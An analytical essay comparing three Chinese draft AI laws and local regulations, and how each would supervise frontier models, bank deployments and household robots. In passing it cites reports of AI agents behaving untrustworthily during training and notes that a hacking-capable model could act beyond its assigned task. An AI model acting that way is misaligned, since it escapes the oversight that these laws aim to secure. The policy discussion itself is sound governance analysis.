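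The academy also produced the first of the AI drafts, usually called the model law. A team under Zhou Hui released version 1.0 in August 2023, and Akin Gump's *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023) records an update that September. Version 2.0 followed in April 2024, with contributors from 20 academies and universities. MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) reports that this version kept the main mechanism, a "negative list" of AI that needs a permit. The article numbers used here come from DigiChina's translation of version 1.0, *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023).

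In March 2024, a second group published a rival text, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which proposes 96 articles and is generally known as the scholars' draft. Its first author, Zhang Linghan, also helped draft the national standard used in filing.

Zhejiang University released the third draft on 24 September 2026. The drafters visited more than 20 AI and internet companies and cut the text from 174 articles to 99. Sun Xiaoxia, who directs the university's institute for digital law, explained the draft's main ideas to Red Star News.

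| | Model law, version 1.0 (2023) | Scholars' draft (2024) | Zhejiang draft (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research and development, provision and use in mainland China, plus activity abroad that may affect China (Article 2) | Development, provision and use, with a similar reach abroad (Article 2) | Six stages, from research and development to retirement |
| Research | In scope; listed types need a permit first (Article 24) | Excludes "scientific research activities" (Article 95) | In scope; nobody may develop a prohibited application |
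| Internal use | In scope | In scope, except personal and family use (Article 95) | Assessment depends on the version, purpose and setting |
| Open source | State support (Article 16), but no exception in the chapter on permits | Excludes free and open-source AI (Article 95) | Sun did not discuss it |
| Special class | AI on the negative list (Article 23); extra duties for foundation models (Article 43) | "Critical AI", including large foundation models (Article 50); general-purpose AI (Article 77) | High-impact tasks |
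| Armed forces | Military departments cooperate with the lead body, within their own responsibilities (Article 12) | The Central Military Commission makes separate rules (Article 95) | Sun did not discuss them |
| Lead body | A National AI Office (Article 12) | A coordination mechanism, with each department responsible for its own field (Articles 58 and 59) | Sun did not name one |

Neither of the two earlier drafts limits its scope to services for the public, which is the most important change. The scholars' draft defines a provider as anyone who provides AI products or services, so a developer that sells a model to one factory would be a provider. This would end the dispute over sales to businesses. The same draft defines AI to include prediction and decision-making, which would bring in a bank's loan-scoring model even though it generates no content. Article 84 also applies the draft to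 state bodies that develop or use AI, so a ministry's internal system would no longer fall outside the rules.

The research exclusion in the scholars' draft is narrower than the one in the Interim Measures, which covers research, development and application. A company could no longer claim the exclusion just because only its own staff used a model. But the draft does not define "scientific research", so a developer could easily use the term for a model it was still training.

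Its exclusion for open source could be much wider. Anyone can download the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and if that makes the model "free and open-source AI", the law would not apply to one of China's strongest models. There are two reasons to doubt such a broad reading. Moonshot published the weights but not everything needed to reproduce the model, so experts could disagree on whether it is open source. And Article 90 separately protects providers of open-source foundation models from joint liability for what others do with those models. Providers would hardly need that protection if the whole law did not apply to them. The drafters may have had hobbyists and small projects in mind, but the text does not limit the exclusion to them.

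The two drafts also define their special classes differently. The body that draws up the model law's negative list would weigh AI's importance to the economy and society, and the harm that could follow if someone attacked, altered, destroyed or stole it. Jason Zhou of the consultancy Concordia AI found the model law "hazy" on which capabilities would count as high risk. The scholars' draft is more specific. Its critical AI class includes AI used in critical information infrastructure, AI with a significant effect on people's lives, freedom or dignity, and foundation models that reach a certain level of "compute, parameters, and scale of use", though the draft gives no figures for that level.

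The Zhejiang draft applies the theory of mismatch from the Twenty-First Century essay by comparing three things. The first is what the system can do, in four grades from assisting people to acting autonomously. The second is how reliable its reasoning is, also in four grades, which depend on qualities such as accuracy, recognising unusual inputs and staying within set limits. The third is the impact of the task, in three grades. The draft presumes a high impact for tasks that affect life and health, personal freedom, major property, jobs, the courts or public safety, among other things.

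### Three systems under the three drafts

The table shows who would supervise three systems that the current rules treat very differently, and from what moment.

| System | Model law | Scholars' draft | Zhejiang draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased frontier model | National AI Office, before development begins, if the negative list includes it | The department responsible, once it classes the model as critical; possibly earlier for general-purpose AI | Unclear until the model has a task |
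| Model on a bank's own servers | National AI Office, through the supplier's permit or filing | Probably the financial regulator; the supplier assesses the risks before the sale | Assessment for the bank's particular use |
| Household robot | National AI Office, through the maker's permit or filing | Several departments; the maker assesses the risks before the sale | Assessment for each kind of task, repeated when the robot changes |

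The model law could reach the frontier model earliest, because a developer whose planned model was on the negative list would need a permit before starting work. Officials would take up to ten working days to check the application and then 45 days to decide, with a possible ten-day extension. The applicant would have to show that it had emergency procedures and "safe and controllable" technical safeguards. It would also have to apply again if technical improvements changed the risks.

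Article 26 requires a security assessment report with the application, but the developer would have to apply before there was a model to test. It could submit results from its previous model, or forecasts from smaller ones. Officials would also have to define the listed models in advance, most likely by computing power or intended purpose. If the list left out frontier models, the developer would still have to carry out its own security testing before putting the model into use. The filing duty for unlisted AI covers "products and services", which may not include an internal model.

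The scholars' draft covers unreleased models less fully than its special class suggests. An unreleased model may need enormous computing power but have few users, so it might not qualify if officials also required a high "scale of use". Even if it did qualify, the duty to register in Article 53 applies to providers, and a developer that keeps a model to itself does not provide it to anyone. Developers must still appoint someone responsible for safety, prepare an emergency plan, and assess the model at least once a year and report to the authorities. A year is a long time between assessments, since Moonshot followed Kimi K3 with K3.1 Pro after only 14 weeks.

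Article 77 of the scholars' draft may do more. It requires developers of general-purpose AI to use "value alignment" and other techniques to make it safe, to assess it regularly in light of its risks and capabilities, and to report the results. The draft defines general-purpose AI as having broad cognitive capabilities that people can apply in several fields, which covers any leading language model. These duties apply whether or not the developer has launched the model. They come closer to what the regulator's critics want than anything in the Interim Measures, provided that the draft's research exclusion does not exempt unlaunched models. A workable rule might end the exclusion on the day the developer's staff begin using the model for ordinary work, such as writing the company's production code.

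The Zhejiang draft is hardest to apply to this case. Its assessment covers a particular version, purpose and environment, and a newly trained model has a version but no purpose or environment yet. The developer could give it a purpose, such as writing code for its engineers, but writing code is not obviously a high-impact task. The danger of a model that is good at hacking is what it might do beyond its assigned task. But Sun also said that grading should reflect the greatest harm a system could cause, and on that principle officials could place such a model in the top grade. Sun acknowledged that the drafters still need to work out how to test a system's reliability and how large a gap counts as a mismatch.

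When a developer installs a model on a bank's own servers so that staff can draft letters, the exemption for internal use currently frees the bank from the Interim Measures. Whether the Measures cover the developer depends on what "the public" means. The model law would treat the developer as providing a product and require a filing, or a permit if the model was on the list. The scholars' draft would require the developer to assess the risks before the sale and keep the report for at least three years.

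The scholars' draft would require much more if the bank connected the model to its core payment system. Officials might regard that system as critical information infrastructure, which would make the model critical AI. The developer would then have to register it within seven working days of receiving official notice. The bank's size and reputation would not make an assistant critical AI if it only drafted letters and had no access to the payment system.

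The result could change again if the bank downloaded a free open model. There would be no seller to assess the risks, and the open-source exclusion might still apply when the bank used the model. In principle, the Zhejiang draft avoids this problem by focusing on tasks. Drafting letters would probably have a low or ordinary impact, but deciding who gets a large loan would affect major property interests, so the same model would need a stricter assessment for that job wherever it came from.

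The household robot that spills boiling soup on an elderly woman goes wrong when it turns her remark into an action, a step that current tests miss. The Zhejiang draft fits this problem unusually well. Sun's example of a mismatch is a system that can keep acting but cannot reliably recognise when something is abnormal, used for a task that directly affects someone's safety. He would also rather give a weak system simpler work than scrap it. The robot could be cleared to fetch blankets but not hot liquids, and a software update that let it use the stove would require a new assessment.

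The model law would at least give the robot one main supervisor, and a robot on the negative list would have to display its permit number. The scholars' draft would still involve several departments but would help the injured woman in court. If officials classed the robot as critical because it could endanger life, the robot's provider would have to prove that the provider was not at fault. She could also claim against the maker or seller if the robot was defective. It would be harder to hold the developer of the robot's language model liable, because Article 90 places liability mainly on those who build on a foundation model. The foundation model's provider is jointly liable only if it knew or should have known of illegal activity and failed to act.

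### One office or several departments

Frontier models are the best argument for a single authority. Under the scholars' draft, each department supervises AI "within its area of responsibility", so no department is clearly responsible for a model that does not yet belong to any field. The coordination mechanism in Article 58 could assign responsibility for such models, but the draft does not require it to. A National AI Office would be responsible for them from the start.

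Banks and robots are arguments against moving supervision to a new office. The financial regulator already has inspectors who understand banks, and a new office would have to hire its own or rely on the regulator's. Even the model law keeps other departments involved, under the office's lead. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024), of Chongqing University of Posts and Telecommunications, list unclear regulators among five problems with China's approach. They propose that central and local government coordinate, with companies and others taking part, but this doesn't settle who decides when two departments disagree.

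It seems more sensible to have a single body supervise general-purpose models until they are put to a particular use, and sector regulators after that, than to leave everything to one or the other. The Cyberspace Administration could be the single body, since it already tests language models, but its authority is based on regulating information content. It is working with the industry ministry and the police on a revised State Council regulation for internet information services, which would give its rules a firmer legal basis but would still cover services rather than models. A national AI law is the more natural place to give a regulator power over models themselves.

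The National Development and Reform Commission has made the most prominent recent statements about the law. It may hope to lead, or it may have discussed the law only because AI is part of the economic plan it was presenting. No official text has named the lead body.

### A statute now or rules by field first

In 2024, the editors of a symposium in Beihang University's journal wrote that support for an AI law was already the mainstream view among Chinese scholars, but that the law's aims, structure and specific rules remained in dispute. The symposium brought together drafters of the model law and the scholars' draft.

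Wang Yi (2026), of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues for a dedicated AI law because the current scattered rules leave some matters unregulated and regulate others twice. Wang would make trustworthiness the law's central purpose, to escape the endless trade-off between safety, efficiency and innovation. The first argument is stronger. A company can have an algorithm filing, a large-model filing and a separate assessment for the same companion app, while a much more capable unreleased model has none.

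Zhi Zhenfeng, who favours separate rules for each field first, also wants legislators to review existing rules and how officials apply them before writing a comprehensive law. The legislature's own position is less clear. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) reports on an article, based on a 2024 speech, by Wang Hongyu, a division chief in the research office of the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission. A tailored approach could mean one law with different rules for different uses, or several separate laws.

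The two earlier drafts partly support Zhi's fear that an early law would consist of empty principles. The model law leaves the contents of its negative list for later, and the scholars' draft leaves the threshold for large foundation models to officials. But waiting is riskier for some systems than for others. Legislators can learn about cars and hospital software from trials, accidents and lawsuits, because these systems are already in use and most mistakes harm a limited number of people. They cannot learn in the same way about a model that its developer never releases, and adding more rules for specific fields will not cover it.

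A short law could avoid much of this difficulty. It could give one body the power to demand information about the largest training runs and to order tests, and leave the thresholds to regulations that officials can update as models improve. All three drafts are broader, and try to cover promotion, liability, users' rights and supervision in one text.

### Complaints about duplicate procedures

Companies want a law partly because they hope it will reduce the number of procedures, whereas the regulator's critics want one for the opposite reason. Scholars told Caixin that the Zhejiang draft responds to three business complaints: repeated compliance work, too many procedures before launch, and the burden on small and medium-sized companies.

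The complaint about repetition is plausible, since much of the paperwork describes the same model. Besides completing its filings and assessment, the small company behind a companion app has to label the app's output and follow another set of rules if the app gives health advice.

A law could merge these procedures or add another. The scholars' draft would create a single national platform for registering critical AI, but its Article 53 would also keep any other registration that existing rules require. Unless the model law replaced the present filings, a chatbot developer would have to file with both the regulator and the National AI Office. The Zhejiang draft's repeated assessments could be an even greater burden for a company that updates its model every few weeks, unless minor updates were exempt.

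A national law could cut procedures for small apps and also supervise frontier models more closely. A company that adds a filed model to a shopping app poses little new danger, and only a handful of Chinese developers can train a model near the frontier. Legislators could drop several steps for thousands of app companies and add a serious test for the frontier developers, and total paperwork would still fall. Whether they would do so depends on whom they listen to, and the Zhejiang team visited companies.

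### What provinces and cities agree on

Local drafts give some evidence of what officials, rather than scholars, are ready to put into law. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed the first local AI regulations in 2022. By mid-October 2026, according to Outlook, Guangzhou's draft was close to its third reading, and drafts from Jiangsu province and the cities of Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen had reached their first. Guangdong province and Hangzhou had released drafts for public comment.

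These drafts are all framed as measures to promote the industry, but their safety provisions are firmer than those in the 2022 regulations. They bring together duties from existing national rules, including model assessments, ethics review, algorithm filing and labelling. They all grade AI by risk, mainly according to how people use it. Nanjing and Hangzhou would let companies test, within set limits, technology whose risks are still uncertain.

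This is much closer to the Zhejiang draft than to the model law's permits. But the agreement is less significant than it looks, because the Zhejiang team developed its text alongside research for two of Hangzhou's draft regulations. Local legislatures must also stay within national law, so their repeating it is unsurprising.

Capability is still one proposed basis for supervision. Dong Yulan, an official at Hangzhou's development and reform commission, told Outlook that the level of supervision should depend on how intelligent a system is, as well as on its setting and a prior risk assessment. But most of the provisions Outlook describes are duties for companies that provide services. The magazine cites recent disclosures of AI agents behaving in untrustworthy ways during training as a reason to make AI more explainable. But Jiangsu's right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions would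 do nothing about an agent that misbehaves during training.

There is less agreement on open source. Hangzhou, home to DeepSeek and Alibaba, would be the first place in China to give open source its own chapter, according to the local newspaper Meiri Shangbao. Its draft would support open-source communities and shield some open-source data from liability, but it would also introduce graded security assessments for open-source AI. This is more cautious than excluding free open-source AI from the law altogether, even though the city has good reason to favor open-source developers. If the national drafters copied it, publishing a strong model's weights could for the first time lead to an assessment of the model itself.

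The city drafts contain plenty of support for robots but less on safety. Hangzhou's covers embodied AI from research through pilot production to building supply chains, and Suzhou's lists embodied AI among the fields where the city would promote the use of AI.

The people Outlook interviewed also want national legislation to settle how to supervise AI across regions. Frontier models are an extreme case, because a developer may have its headquarters in Hangzhou, train its model in Inner Mongolia and sell access in every province, and no city can inspect all of that on its own.
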